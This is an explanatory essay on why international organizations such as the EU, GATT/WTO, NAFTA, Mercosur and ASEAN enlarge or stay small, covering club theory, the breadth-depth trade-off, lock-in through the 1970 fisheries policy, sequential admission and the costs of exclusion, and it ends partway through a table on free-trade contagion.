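# Why international clubs enlarge or stay small

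## What an international club is and what could make it grow

States set up international organizations by agreement to do things that none of them does well alone, such as keeping trade open, lending to governments in trouble or controlling a dangerous technology. Some of these organizations have grown much more than others. Twenty-three states founded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), now includes almost every large trading economy. The European Union (EU) grew from a community of six states to 27. The G7, in which rich democracies coordinate their economic policies, has the same seven national members as in 1976.

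An international club is a body whose members decide who else may join. A club's breadth is the number of states that take part, and its depth is how much the rules demand of them. Scholars have several explanations for why some clubs open up while others stay closed for decades. They usually start with a theory that the economist James Buchanan developed using the example of a swimming pool.

### Buchanan's rule

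Economists sort goods by whether the provider can shut people out and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Anghel and Jones illustrate the four combinations in *From Club to Commons* (2025), a short book on the EU. An apple is a private good, because its owner can keep it from others and eating it leaves nothing for anyone else. Outdoor air is a public good, because nobody can fence it off and one person's breathing leaves no less for others. A river fishery is a common-pool resource, because it is hard to keep out the people who live beside it and every catch leaves fewer fish for the rest. A video subscription is a club good, because the company can lock out non-payers and a new subscriber takes nothing from the existing ones.

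Few shared goods are that pure, since roads, parks and libraries all fill up. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) describes a 1965 article in which Buchanan analyzed the cases in between. Members of a swimming club must decide how large a pool to build and how many people to admit. Each newcomer lowers each member's share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. The members should keep admitting people until the saving to each of them from one more member just equals the discomfort of the extra crowding.

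Suppose a pool costs $10,000 a year, split equally among the members, and crowding costs each member $1 a year for every person in the club. Each member's total cost is $250 with either 50 members ($200 in fees plus $50 in crowding) or 200 members ($50 plus $200). The total is lowest, at $200, with 100 members. The hundredth member saves each of the others about $1.01 in fees and adds $1 in crowding, while the next would save them only 99 cents each and add the same crowding. The best membership also depends on the size of the pool. If a pool twice the size costs $15,000 a year and halves the crowding cost, the best membership rises to 173 and each member's total falls to about $173, so the members do better to build the larger pool and let more people in. Buchanan therefore solved for pool size and membership together.

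Buchanan wanted to know when people would pay for shared goods without a government to tax them (Marciano 2021, *James Buchanan*). He expected this far more of small groups, in which each person adapts to what the others do, than of large ones. His motive matters for how students of world politics later used the idea, because states have no government above them and so rely heavily on voluntary clubs.

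Crowding seldom limits an international organization, because a new member rarely leaves less of something like a tariff agreement for the others. In *International Organizations and the Theory of Clubs*, Faíña Medín, García Lorenzo and López-Rodríguez (2010) replace crowding with the cost of living with decisions that a government dislikes. In their model the benefit of belonging always rises with the organization's size. The cost also rises, and does so faster when decisions are more binding and members more unlike one another. A government favours enlargement until the gain from a bigger organization equals the added risk of unwelcome decisions, including the risk created by the newcomer's differences. The model therefore implies that large organizations need weak commitments. They assume how benefits and costs change with size, so the model makes an intuition exact without testing it.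 Because countries join whole, as they also point out, a real club can rarely stop at its best size and must end up smaller or larger.

### Breadth against depth

The breadth-depth trade-off is the claim that a club that admits more states must ask less of each. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains this with a model by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. Eleven states are ordered by how much pollution each would like to allow, from state 1 (the least) to state 11 (the most). Members choose one common limit by majority vote, so the middle member's preferred limit wins. If all eleven join, state 6 sets the limit. If only states 1 to 5 join, state 3 sets it, and the limit is much stricter. This is the reason for the advice to start with the keenest states and admit others as they become willing, which is called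 sequential admission. The early European Community is the standard example.

Gilligan objects to the assumption of a single limit for all members. Where members may accept different obligations, a reluctant state can take on a light duty without loosening anyone else's, as when the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases gave countries different emission targets. In his bargaining model, each state has its own policy, and the trade-off disappears because keeping a state out only forfeits what that state would have contributed. The common-limit model also has the odd consequence that, in the five-member club, states 1 and 2 could pollute more than they wished and still comply. The trade-off should therefore be strong where a club needs one rule for everybody, such as a common currency, and weaken where duties can differ.

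The evidence for a tradeoff between the depth of an agreement and the number of its members is mixed. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, note that the few studies comparing agreements with one another find little support for it. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, object that depth has several dimensions, so a single scale from shallow to deep is misleading. Bearce and colleagues instead followed the same institutions as they grew. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them, to estimate how much extra trade came with joint membership of GATT and, separately, of the WTO. Both institutions raised trade most when they had the fewest members, and the effect shrank as membership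 grew until it was statistically insignificant.

They attribute the finding to consensus decision-making. Each new member added a government that could block new rules and, under GATT, rulings in trade disputes. Much else in world trade changed as membership grew over those decades, so the number of members may partly be a proxy for other changes. Still, the finding concerns a body that decides by consensus, where Gilligan's solution of giving members separate duties helps least.

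### Who asks and who admits

An international club normally grows only when an outsider wants to join and the existing members agree to admit it. The demand for membership comes from outsiders, who may want the club's benefits, a vote on rules that already affect them, or relief from losses the club causes. Members control the supply, and they decide whether admitting a newcomer is worth diluting their own share in the club. A club can stay small because nobody applies or because its members reject applicants, and the number of members is not enough to determine which.

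On the supply side, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal offered three conjectures in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001). Members restrict entry more when cheating is tempting, because each extra member makes the rules harder to enforce. They also restrict it more when they cannot tell what applicants really want, and then use demanding entry conditions as a filter. NATO, for example, requires political and military reforms before it admits a state, which would deter a government that meant to shirk. Members open up when they disagree over how to divide the gains, since a larger group offers more ways to compensate a loser. Koremenos and colleagues did not derive these conjectures formally, and the conjectures can conflict in a single case. The article also mentions a practical reason to be inclusive, since states left outside may evade or undermine the rules.

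The club's purpose also matters. In *A Theory of International Organization* (2019), Hooghe, Lenz and Marks argue that bodies with broad, open-ended aims stay selective because such aims require shared norms, while bodies with one narrow task take in everyone the problem affects. They tested their theory on 76 organizations between 1950 and 2010. Even a body with a narrow task can have only a handful of members, as does the commission that regulates shipping on the Rhine. Admitting the Netherlands or Estonia would make the Nordic Council much more diverse, whereas one more member changes little in an organization that is already large and mixed.

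There are several positions between membership and exclusion. Association gives an outsider some of the club's benefits by treaty, usually in return for following the rules that go with them. Norway trades in the EU's single market on these terms but has no vote in the EU. An observer may attend meetings but cannot vote. An adherent follows the club's rules without being a member. These positions suit members who want an outsider's cooperation without sharing control, and outsiders who want access without all the duties of membership.

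Arrangements short of full membership make it hard to date a club's enlargement. Some territories took part in GATT without formal membership, and in a long dispute over whether GATT raised trade, one side's argument depended on counting them alongside formal members. In the 1990s the EU signed cooperation agreements with Central and Eastern European countries, partly to avoid promising them membership. Most of those countries joined within about a decade of signing.

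### Six explanations and the traces they leave

Founders may want to settle the rules before others join. On this account, a few like-minded states agree on the rules, keep out those that would have weakened them, and then admit any state that accepts them. This locks the rules in, because later members and later governments of the founding states find them hard to undo.

A club can also harm non-members. When members trade more with one another, non-members lose orders and investment, and they may join even though they would rather the club had never existed. The harm of exclusion is greatest where the founders have go-it-alone power, meaning they can proceed without the others and so remove the option of keeping things as they were.

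Sometimes a club's members need outsiders to join. When pollution, disease or laundered money crosses borders, rules that bind only members fail to protect even the members.

Legitimacy is the belief that a body has the right to make its rules. If outsiders or voters at home stop believing this about a small club, its members may enlarge it to restore their authority. They may also admit applicants because they have publicly endorsed a principle that would make refusal shameful, which is known as rhetorical entrapment.

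Shifts in power affect institutions through bargaining. A state that has grown richer or stronger since an institution was founded can offer or threaten more than its place there reflects, and the members may give it privileges in return for its support. These adjustments tend to come late. Koremenos and colleagues observe that Japan and Germany still play modest roles in the United Nations because nobody has reversed the 1944–45 decision to leave them off the Security Council.

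Finally, some clubs exist to withhold goods from certain buyers. One outside seller willing to supply those buyers can defeat such a supplier cartel, so its members need to include every significant producer but have little reason to include anyone else.

If these explanations are right, enlargements should look different in each case:

| Explanation | Who asks first | Who resists | When entry happens | On what terms |
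|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Outsiders, often before the rules are complete | Founders, until they have settled the rules | Soon after the founders finish a major rule | Existing rules in full, with time to adjust but no rewriting |
| Cost of exclusion | Outsiders most dependent on members' markets | Groups in the applicant state that preferred the old position | After the club forms or deepens, or after a competitor joins | The applicant makes most of the concessions |
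| Spillovers | Members, who invite | Outsiders that profit from staying out | After harm from outside becomes visible | Money, technology or lighter duties; sometimes threats |
| Legitimacy | Excluded states and critics at home | Members that value small, quick meetings | After a public failure, or when exclusion plainly contradicts a professed principle | Seats by region or representativeness, with little regard to contribution |
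| Power shifts | The rising state | Members whose share of control would shrink | Late, once the rising state can help in a crisis or build a rival body | Specially bargained votes and privileges |
| Supplier coverage | Members, who court a new producer | The producer's exporters, and members that doubt its controls | When a state becomes able to make the goods | Proof of working export controls |

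Generous payments to an applicant are evidence against the idea that states join because they lose by staying out, since such states should not need to be paid to join. Admitting a state that makes none of the controlled goods is evidence against the idea that clubs grow to cover more suppliers.

Several explanations often fit one enlargement. When the EU opened accession negotiations with Ukraine in June 2024, Ukrainian firms depended on the European market (cost of exclusion), the war had sent refugees and insecurity into member states (spillovers), European leaders had publicly promised support (legitimacy), and Ukraine had to adopt the existing body of EU law (lock-in). More than one explanation can apply partly because they answer different questions, namely why Ukraine applied, why the members agreed and what they required. A single change can also set off several mechanisms at once.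 A fast-growing economy becomes a bigger trading partner, a bigger polluter, a stronger bargainer and perhaps a maker of controlled goods. Official statements are weak evidence of which mechanisms mattered, since few governments announce that they joined because they had no choice. The order of events, the applicants whom members refused and the concessions each side made are better evidence.

### Clubs that grow past their best size

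In Buchanan's theory, as a club nears its best size, its members halt its growth, or some of them leave and found another. Ahrens (2005) treated the EU as such a club, providing goods that only members enjoy and that one member's use does not diminish. Anghel and Jones argue in *The enlargement of international organizations* (2024), and later at greater length in their book, that this misclassifies the EU. They say the EU may have begun as a club, but its success changed the kind of good it provides.

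Anghel and Jones's *Why EU reform and enlargement belong together* names three conditions for a club good to become a common resource, each necessary and none sufficient alone. Outsiders gain access to the good, competition over it increases, and members tighten their rules in response. In the EU, foreign firms sell in the single market, foreigners hold euros, and people fleeing conflict seek safety in member states, all without their governments having joined. A member that borrows carelessly inside the shared currency can also leave the others to pay. Like a fishery, the good can be exhausted if its users show no restraint. Members therefore accept closer surveillance of one another. They may also admit a neighbour whose firms and workers are already deeply involved in the market, so that its government enforces the same discipline at home. The paper calls enlargement "the governance tool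 of last resort".

This changes club theory in two ways. First, refusing an applicant no longer keeps the club at its best size, because the applicant's citizens and companies already use the good. The members can decide only whether those users come under a government that takes responsibility for them. Second, a club can add members and deepen cooperation at the same time. Anghel and Jones read the EU's Amsterdam Treaty of 1997 as partly a response to the 1995 enlargement, and the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 as a delayed response to the enlargements of 2004 and 2007.

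That is nearly the opposite of what Faíña Medín and colleagues expect and of what Bearce and colleagues found for GATT. Voting rules are a likely reason for the difference. The EU moved towards qualified majorities as it grew, so on many questions one government could no longer block the rest, while GATT and the WTO kept deciding by consensus. Growth seems to go with stricter rules only where members have already given up some of their power to block decisions.

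The fishery comparison is limited because a caught fish is gone, while a new firm that takes customers from its rivals in the single market also gives buyers more choice, as Anghel and Jones accept. Depletion is easier to see in a shared currency, where one government's debts can damage everyone's credit. Anghel and Jones also treat tighter rules as both a sign that a club has become a common pool and the members' remedy for it, so it is hard to say what a counterexample would look like. They study a single organization with unusually open borders between its members. Where members can still exclude outsiders, as with shared intelligence or a closely held technology, an applicant has no access to the good before it joins, and Buchanan's stopping rule still applies.

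## The European Community: rules first, new members later

In the 1960s the European Community could still exclude outsiders from its market. Six states (France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) had founded it in the 1950s, abolished tariffs on one another's goods and charged a common tariff on everyone else's. Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Norway applied to join early in the decade. French President Charles de Gaulle vetoed British entry in 1963 and again in 1967. The other three applications stalled too, because none of those governments planned to join without Britain. De Gaulle resigned in April 1969, and that December the Six agreed to open negotiations.

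Britain, Ireland and Denmark joined in 1973, Greece in 1981, and Spain and Portugal in 1986, bringing the membership to twelve. All of them, like the states that joined in 1995 and 2004, had to accept the *acquis communautaire*, the existing members' accumulated treaties, laws and decisions. An applicant could negotiate how long it had to adapt but, officially, not the rules themselves. In September 1970 the six founding members told the Irish delegation that applicants must accept everything decided up to the end of the negotiations. This let the six keep making binding rules during the negotiations, as they did on fishing.

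### The fisheries rule of June 1970

The idea of a common fisheries policy predates the accession talks. Geary's *Ireland's EEC Enlargement Negotiations and the Common Fisheries Policy, 1970-1972* traces it to France, whose fish imports rose from 95,000 tons in 1957 to 242,000 in 1962 and whose government wanted help for its fleet. The European Commission, the Community's executive, published a draft on 13 September 1968, according to the Irish parliament's record *EEC Fisheries Regulation* (1978). De Gaulle was still in office and enlargement was blocked, so the Six cannot have devised the policy to trap the applicants.

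The timing of the agreement is harder to excuse. The Six had argued over the draft for nearly two years, mainly about money for modernizing fleets and about equal access, the rule that boats from any member state may fish in the waters of every other. Germany and the Netherlands insisted on equal access, and France wanted the money. Sicco Mansholt, the agriculture commissioner, linked the two in a new proposal meant to settle the dispute before the accession talks began. The ministers agreed on the outline on 30 June 1970, the day the talks opened. Geary found that France and the Commission insisted that the policy take effect in time to count as part of the acquis. Allers, in *Attacking the Sacred Cow*, a study of Norway's negotiations, also concludes that the timing was deliberate. The ministers adopted the access rule that October in *Regulation (EEC) No 2141/70* (EUR-Lex, 1970). They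 also reserved later changes to the policy for the foreign ministers, who were running the accession talks. Geary suspects that the foreign ministers did not trust their agriculture colleagues to defend the policy.

The six founders had good reason to agree on equal access to fishing waters before the Community grew. Patrick Hillery, Ireland's foreign minister, pointed out that the four applicants would account for 60 per cent of the fisheries in the enlarged Community. The Six were net importers of fish, while Britain and Norway were net exporters, as a speaker reminded the House of Commons (Hansard, 1971). Equal access would have had little chance in a Community of ten. The Six gave up little by agreeing to it among themselves, because most of the fishing it would open up was in the waters of states that had no vote yet.

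The applicants failed to unite against the Six's common fisheries policy. In March 1970 an MP asked the British government to call a fisheries conference with the other three applicants. The minister refused, partly because the Six had not yet agreed on a policy (Hansard, 1970). Once they had, Britain asked them to postpone it until the applicants could take part, but they declined. Denmark liked the policy because its boats fished in distant waters. Norway expected to get better terms by negotiating alone. It had complained in a June 1971 memorandum, now in the CVCE archive of documents on European integration, that the Community had designed its fish market around conditions on the Continent.

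Most Irish boats fished close to shore, and Ireland feared for more than 5,000 jobs. It proposed keeping the existing twelve-mile national limits until the enlarged Community could write a fisheries policy together. Edmund Wellenstein, a senior Commission official, rejected this in October 1971. He argued that the Six had needed about a decade to agree and that ten states might not agree within a reasonable time. This is the best case for lock-in, since a rule that is unfair to newcomers may still be better than no rule. The argument is weaker here because Ireland proposed keeping limits that already worked. Britain backed the Irish plan for a few weeks, then dropped it as the Commission offered longer limits around British coasts. Geary thinks a united front might have got the policy shelved.

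Although the applicants were divided, they won considerable concessions. The Commission had first offered to reserve a three-mile strip for local boats for five years. Under the final terms, set out in CVCE's *Outcome of the negotiations with the applicant countries* (1972), every member could reserve its waters out to six miles until the end of 1982 for boats that traditionally fished there from local ports. The limit was twelve miles along listed stretches of coast, including Shetland and Orkney, western Ireland, the Faroe Islands, Greenland and Brittany. Norway obtained twelve miles along almost its entire coast, as well as a protocol recommending that the Community take special account of Norway when it decided what should happen after 1982. According to Allers, fisheries was the only subject in the negotiation on which the Six abandoned their opening position.

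The founders wanted Norway to join, but they kept their rule and did not offer it a legal guarantee beyond 1982. Norway's fisheries minister resigned over this two days before the government signed the accession treaty, and in September 1972 Norwegian voters rejected membership. Farm policy and wartime memories also counted against joining, and many Norwegians had disliked the Community well before 1970. Still, Allers shows that the June decision turned the fishing industry from fairly favourable to hostile and gave opponents their best example of how large members would treat a small one.

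### Does lock-in last?

The best-known general account of lock-in is *After Victory* (2001), by the political scientist G. John Ikenberry, which studies the settlements after major wars, chiefly those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The strongest state after a war knows that its lead will shrink. It can exploit the lead while it lasts, withdraw, or use it to build institutions that will still serve its interests when it is weaker. Other states will not join such institutions if they expect the victor to bully or abandon them. The victor therefore has to bind itself too, by following the rules and giving weaker states a regular say, which Ikenberry calls strategic restraint. Over time governments, firms and officials arrange their affairs around the institution, and replacing it becomes harder than putting up with it. He thinks democracies strike such bargains more easily, because foreigners can watch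 how they make decisions and lobby them.

The American-led order after 1945 fits this account best, and its survival after the Soviet Union collapsed is Ikenberry's strongest evidence. But the United States was still the most powerful state in the world when he wrote, so we can infer little from the order's survival about whether it would outlast American decline. He also compares only a handful of settlements, and fear of the Soviet Union gave Western Europe a separate reason to accept American leadership.

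The fisheries rule is a smaller test, and here the founders' position did weaken. The Six wrote the rule while they had a temporary advantage, and it lasted after they let in states with opposed interests. In 1976, with Britain, Ireland and Denmark now voting, the Community replaced the 1970 regulation with one that still required members to give one another's boats equal access, according to the summary in FAOLEX's *Council Regulation (EEC) No. 101/76* (1976). A year later the members extended their fishing limits to 200 miles, so a principle they had agreed when national limits were narrow now applied to a far larger area. Equal access is still the general rule in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022).

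The coastal exception granted to the applicants has proved as durable as the founders' rule of equal access, even though it had an expiry date. Without a renewal, it would have lapsed at the end of 1982 and foreign boats could have fished up to the beaches. The members renewed it, and they have done so in every decade since. One renewal, in a regulation reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, ran to 2012. The latest, which European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2495* (2022) dates to 14 December 2022, runs to the end of 2032. The states that gained from equal access could block its repeal, which could explain why that rule lasted without Ikenberry's mechanism. But blocking power cannot explain the renewals of the exception, since each one needed a fresh agreement. The reasons given in the 2022 text are closer to Ikenberry's mechanism: coastal communities have come to depend on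 the protected zones, the zones have helped to conserve stocks, and ending them would upset a settled balance. Self-interest is also part of the explanation, since France and other founders have protected coasts too.

Norway's refusal fits the other half of his argument, that weaker states accept lasting rules in exchange for a voice and restraint from stronger states. The Six offered little restraint and no voice on fish until late in the talks, and Norway, the applicant with the most at stake, stayed out.

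Greece, Spain and Portugal emerged from dictatorship in the mid-1970s, and their new governments wanted membership partly because the Community's rules would bind their successors and make a return to dictatorship harder. The older members again set hard terms on fishing. Spain entered with a large fleet. According to a later regulation in Lexploria, the accession act for Spain and Portugal allowed any adjustments to the fisheries arrangements to take effect only on 1 January 1996, ten years after entry. Britain and Ireland, which had protested against the founders' methods in 1971, were now among the members setting these terms.

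New members were better at changing the Community's spending than its rules. Britain won a permanent rebate on its budget contribution in 1984, after years of obstructing other business. Greece threatened to hold up the entry of Spain and Portugal until the members agreed, in 1985, to a programme of aid for Mediterranean regions. In both cases the other members needed the newcomer's consent to their next project. Lock-in is weaker when founders want further agreements that require everyone's signature.

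The equal access rule for fishing stopped applying to British waters when Britain left the EU in 2020, and the two sides had to negotiate access in a separate agreement. Geary shows that Ireland had been willing to accept a bad fisheries policy for the sake of farm subsidies and the wider market. A state that no longer values the other benefits of membership has no such reason to accept a rule it dislikes.

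### Why the order of entry matters

The Six locked in a rule that favoured them at the applicants' expense. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, whose pollution example showed why a wider club may settle on weaker rules, offer a different reason for starting small. They argue that, as members' wishes change, a club that lets in the willing first can end up with the same members as one open to all from the start, but with stricter rules.

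Their example has 31 states, ordered from the keenest on cooperation (state 1) to the most reluctant (state 31), and a club that needs a two-thirds majority, 21 votes, to change its treaty. The treaty might set a common tariff, with state 1 preferring 11 per cent, state 2 preferring 12, and so on up to 41 per cent for state 31. If the tariff is 31 per cent, the preference of state 21, only states 1 to 20 want to cut it, which is one vote too few. If it is 21 per cent, the preference of state 11, only states 12 to 31 want to raise it, which is again 20 votes. Any tariff from 21 to 31 per cent is therefore stable, so if the members first choose one in that range, they cannot change it.

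Suppose all 31 states gradually become more liberal, so that each wants a lower tariff than before, and the treaty tariff starts at 26 per cent, the preference of the middle state. The tariff stays there until every state's preferred tariff has fallen by more than five points, because until then state 21 will not vote for a cut. After that, the treaty tariff falls in step with the preference of state 21, one of the more reluctant members, for as long as the trend continues. When preferences have fallen by seven points, the treaty tariff is 24 per cent, while the middle state wants 19.

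Suppose instead that the seven keenest states start alone and decide by simple majority. State 4 is the middle member, so they agree on a tariff of 14 per cent. They wait until preferred tariffs have fallen by seven points, then adopt the two-thirds rule and admit the other 24 states. State 11 now wants 14 per cent. Twenty states want a higher tariff, but they fall short of the two-thirds needed to raise it. The tariff therefore stays at 14 per cent, whereas the same states with the same preferences would have one of 24 per cent if all 31 had joined at once. This difference is the argument for sequential admission, though in practice a club would admit the other 24 gradually.

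The example also shows why the voting rule should change as the club grows. In a small group of keen states whose views are moving the same way, majority voting lets the treaty keep up with the middle member's preference, and a two-thirds rule would only slow it down. Once the reluctant states join, majority voting would let them undo the founders' work, in the example by raising the tariff to 19 per cent, the new middle preference. A two-thirds rule prevents this unless the founders cut the tariff too far before admitting the reluctant states. If the founders had cut it to 7 per cent, 27 of the 31 members would have wanted it higher, enough to raise it even under the two-thirds rule.

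The Community followed this advice on membership but did nearly the reverse on voting. After a crisis in 1965 and 1966, France secured an understanding that governments would not be outvoted on matters they considered very important. The Six therefore worked by near-unanimity when they were few and alike. Majority voting spread only after 1987, when there were twelve members with much less in common. Under the model, this should have slowed the founders down and then let the newcomers change their rules. Decisions were slow in the 1970s, but the wider membership did not undo the single market. One likely reason is that changing Community law normally required a proposal from the Commission, which did not want to weaken it.

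Downs and his co-authors tested their argument on trade and the environment. They ran trade regressions for 21 countries from 1953 to 1992, which covers the Community's growth from six members to twelve. They also compared environmental treaties that began with a few keen states with treaties that sought wide membership at once. They took both sets of results as support for the model. Neither comparison can easily show that the order of entry was the cause. The countries that built the Community were neighbours that wanted to trade a lot with one another, and they would probably have done so whichever states had joined first. Environmental treaties with few founders often deal with one sea or river basin, where strict rules are easier to agree on than for a global problem. GATT also began small and admitted others later, yet Bearce and colleagues found that its effect on trade faded.

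Downs and his co-authors think their model fits security bodies worst. One likely reason is its assumption that states left outside do no harm while they wait and become more willing to join over time. In arms control, the most reluctant state is often the one the others most need to restrain, so starting without it may achieve little. An alliance that admits its keenest applicants can also frighten the state it leaves out, which may then arm itself instead of becoming more willing to join. The model also measures a club's benefits by the level of cooperation among its members, which is a poor guide when the main question is how an outsider will react.

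### When members misjudge an applicant

In the sequential model, members know what each applicant wants. Gray, Lindstädt and Slapin assume the opposite in *The Dynamics of Enlargement in International Organizations* (2017), because applicants have reasons to hide their intentions and governments change after entry. Greece, for example, sent the EU false statistics on its public finances. A club may therefore admit a state that pulls it in a direction its members did not want.

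One paper uses an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many separate actors follow simple rules over many rounds. Members sit at points on a line from 1 to 100, which could stand for trade policy or ideology. In each round one applicant appears, usually near the average member. Each member estimates the applicant's position, and the estimate is less accurate the further away the applicant is. A member votes yes if it believes the newcomer would shift the club's pivotal voter, whose position decides policy, closer to itself. Successful applicants vote in later rounds.

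Under majority voting, no applicant would get in if every member judged applicants correctly. Suppose an applicant is to the left of the pivotal member. Members on the left would welcome it, but the pivotal member and everyone to the right would form a majority against it. An applicant gets in only when some members who would lose from its admission mistake it for an ally. Once admitted, it tends to vote for applicants like itself, so one mistake can lead to others.

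Gray and colleagues ran the simulation from 100 different starting memberships, each with four to 30 states. They ran each one 300 times, for 150 rounds. Clubs whose founders stood in separate clusters admitted more new members, and their middle position shifted further. This held whether admission needed 50, 67 or 75 per cent of the votes. Clubs with more founders shifted less. The distance between the two most extreme founders had no consistent effect.

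They summarize this as diverse clubs enlarging faster, which is hard to reconcile with their own proposition that small, homogeneous clubs go through more rounds of enlargement, each with less effect. The simulations support the narrower claim that clubs divided into camps grow more and change more. The Community fits the proposition about homogeneous clubs better, since its six founders were fairly alike and it has enlarged repeatedly.

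Their example of a misjudged applicant is Venezuela's entry into Mercosur, a trade bloc that Brazil, Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay founded in 1991 to open their markets. After financial crises in Brazil in 1999 and Argentina in 2001, Venezuela's oil attracted both governments, and they expected they could manage its president, Hugo Chávez. A former Brazilian foreign minister called this a tremendous error: "They thought they could influence Chavez, but he can't be influenced." The bloc's language then moved away from free markets and towards Chávez's ideas of regional solidarity.

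The details fit the model less well. The former minister made that remark in a newspaper article in January 2007, and Venezuela became a full member only in 2012, so Brazil and Argentina had five years to act on the warning. Paraguay had judged Venezuela accurately and its senate had refused to ratify the entry, but the other three governments completed it while Paraguay was suspended. Brazil and Argentina also wanted oil and a political partner. The model leaves out such gains because its members care only about the club's final policy.

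ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, is a harder case still. Its founders set it up in 1967 partly as a defence against communism, but it admitted communist Vietnam in 1995. Two years later it agreed to take in Cambodia, Laos and military-ruled Myanmar, although newspapers warned that it would lose its common identity. Its members must have known that these governments were not like-minded. Gray and colleagues acknowledge that ASEAN wanted to represent the region's many kinds of government, and that its members accepted more diversity in order to do so.

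Misjudgment is easier to see in how members react once they discover it. Gray and colleagues argue that Mexico's financial collapse in 1994, soon after it had joined the United States and Canada in a free-trade agreement, made the US Congress unwilling to admit Chile, by most accounts the best-qualified applicant in Latin America. The founders of the European Community guarded against misjudgment differently, by making applicants negotiate over the existing law before entry. These negotiations showed where each applicant would struggle, but not what later governments would want. Britain's Conservative government signed the accession treaty in 1972, and the Labour government elected in 1974 began to renegotiate the terms within weeks of taking office.

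## NAFTA and the EFTA states: joining because staying out got worse

Britain preferred a free-trade area covering all of Western Europe to membership of the European Community, but France blocked the plan in 1958. Britain then set up a smaller free-trade area, the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), with Austria, Denmark, Norway, Portugal, Sweden and Switzerland. The Community's six members were a much bigger market, and their common tariff put British firms at a disadvantage there. That disadvantage helped lead Britain to make its first application to join in 1961.

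### Free to refuse and still worse off

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber built a theory around such cases in *Ruling the world* (2000), which disputes the idea that states join institutions because every member gains. According to Cafruny's (2001) review, Gruber thinks both leading schools of international relations theory wrongly assume mutual benefit.

Suppose three states each have a payoff of 10 under the old arrangements. Two of them can form a club that gives each of them 13 if the third stays out and 14 if it joins. The third state would get 5 outside the club and 8 inside, so it joins, and ends up 2 worse off than before the club existed. Nobody threatened it, and it could have refused. The three states now have 36 in total instead of 30, so the founders could have compensated the third state, but they didn't need to.

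The founders have go-it-alone power because they can get 13 without the third state. If they could get only 9, they would not go ahead alone, and the third state could keep its 10 by refusing to sign. The founders need not intend any harm, whereas the members of the ozone treaty banned some trade with non-members to put pressure on them.

The third state could instead organize other outsiders against the club, as Britain tried to do with EFTA. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join when, by balance-of-power thinking, they should resist, but disagrees with him about why such resistance has declined.

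### Mexico, Canada and the United States

The United States and Canada agreed on a free-trade deal in 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. That year the Mexican government of Carlos Salinas was still seeking only agreements with the United States on particular industries. In June 1990 Salinas and President George H. W. Bush announced that they would pursue a full free-trade agreement.

The announcement forced the Canadian government to decide whether to enter another round of talks, according to *The State, Global Economy and Domestic Politics*, a study of Canadian trade policy. Canada already had access to the American market and would now have to share it with Mexico. But if Canada stayed out, only the United States would have free access to both of the other countries, making it the obvious place to build a factory serving all three. In *North American Free Trade, Public Goods,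 and Asymmetrical Bargaining*, Cameron attributes Canada's reluctance to its politicians' expectation that a three-way deal would bring neither large economic benefits nor more influence. Canada joined the talks anyway, and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994.

Gruber argued in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999) that nobody forced the Mexican and Canadian governments to join NAFTA, yet both joined an arrangement they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked". In his account, the American deal with Canada took away Mexico's old position, and the prospect of an American deal with Mexico then took away Canada's. The evidence for Canada is good, since its government joined mainly to protect what it already had. Mexico's motives are much more disputed.

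### The European Monetary System

Gruber's other main case is the European Monetary System, which began in March 1979. Its members agreed to keep their currencies within fixed margins of one another. Gruber (1999), in *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power*, argues that France and Germany could create such a system by themselves. Italy and Britain would have preferred a Europe in which all currencies floated, but they could now only join or float beside a stable bloc. He claims that they joined only because the option they preferred was gone.

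Italy and Britain, however, chose differently. Italy entered at the start, with a margin of 6 per cent either way instead of the usual 2.25. Britain joined the system in name but kept the pound out of its exchange rate mechanism, which limited currency movements, until October 1990. The disadvantages of exclusion alone do not explain this difference. *Politics and Exchange Rates*, a study of the 1978 negotiations, attributes the two countries' choices to domestic politics and institutions, including relations between banks and industry. Aspinwall also finds that neither economic circumstances nor interests account for the difference, and that governments joined where centrists held power.

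Gruber's account fits Britain's entry into the Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1990 better. By then the mechanism had lasted eleven years and its members were planning a single currency. Currency traders forced Britain and Italy out in September 1992. Italy went back in 1996 because it wanted to adopt the euro, but Britain never did, and its economy grew steadily with a floating pound. British ministers had probably overestimated what staying out would cost.

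The founders of the system also left its terms loose, so members could renegotiate their exchange rates from time to time. Gruber (2005), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, suggests a political reason. A state that joined reluctantly may later elect a government hostile to the arrangement, and loose terms let that government lighten its burden without attacking the institution. Founders with go-it-alone power may therefore do better with weaker rules than they could impose. The Six instead imposed strong rules on fishing in 1970, which helped turn Norway against joining.

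### How one entry leads to another

Gruber's theory treats each government as having a single payoff. The economist Richard Baldwin's 1993 domino theory explains where the pressure on the government comes from. When some countries remove trade barriers among themselves, their buyers switch from outside suppliers to suppliers within the group. Economists call this trade diversion. Exporters in the excluded countries lose sales and lobby their governments to join. Each new member makes the protected market larger, so exporters in the remaining countries lose more and lobby harder. A single agreement can therefore set off a series of applications from governments that had been content to stay out.

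Baldwin and Jaimovich (2010), in *Are Free Trade Agreements Contagious?*, extend the theory from blocs with a common tariff to separate deals between pairs of countries. Their model has three countries of equal size. A number between 0 (tariffs that stop all trade) and 1 (free trade) measures how open each border is. If every border starts at one half and normal profits are 100, their formulas give the following profits for a typical firm, before new firms enter or old ones close:

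| Free-trade agreements | Firm in A | Firm in B | Firm in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B with C | 90 | 105 | 105 |
| B with C, and A with B | 93 | 113 | 93 |
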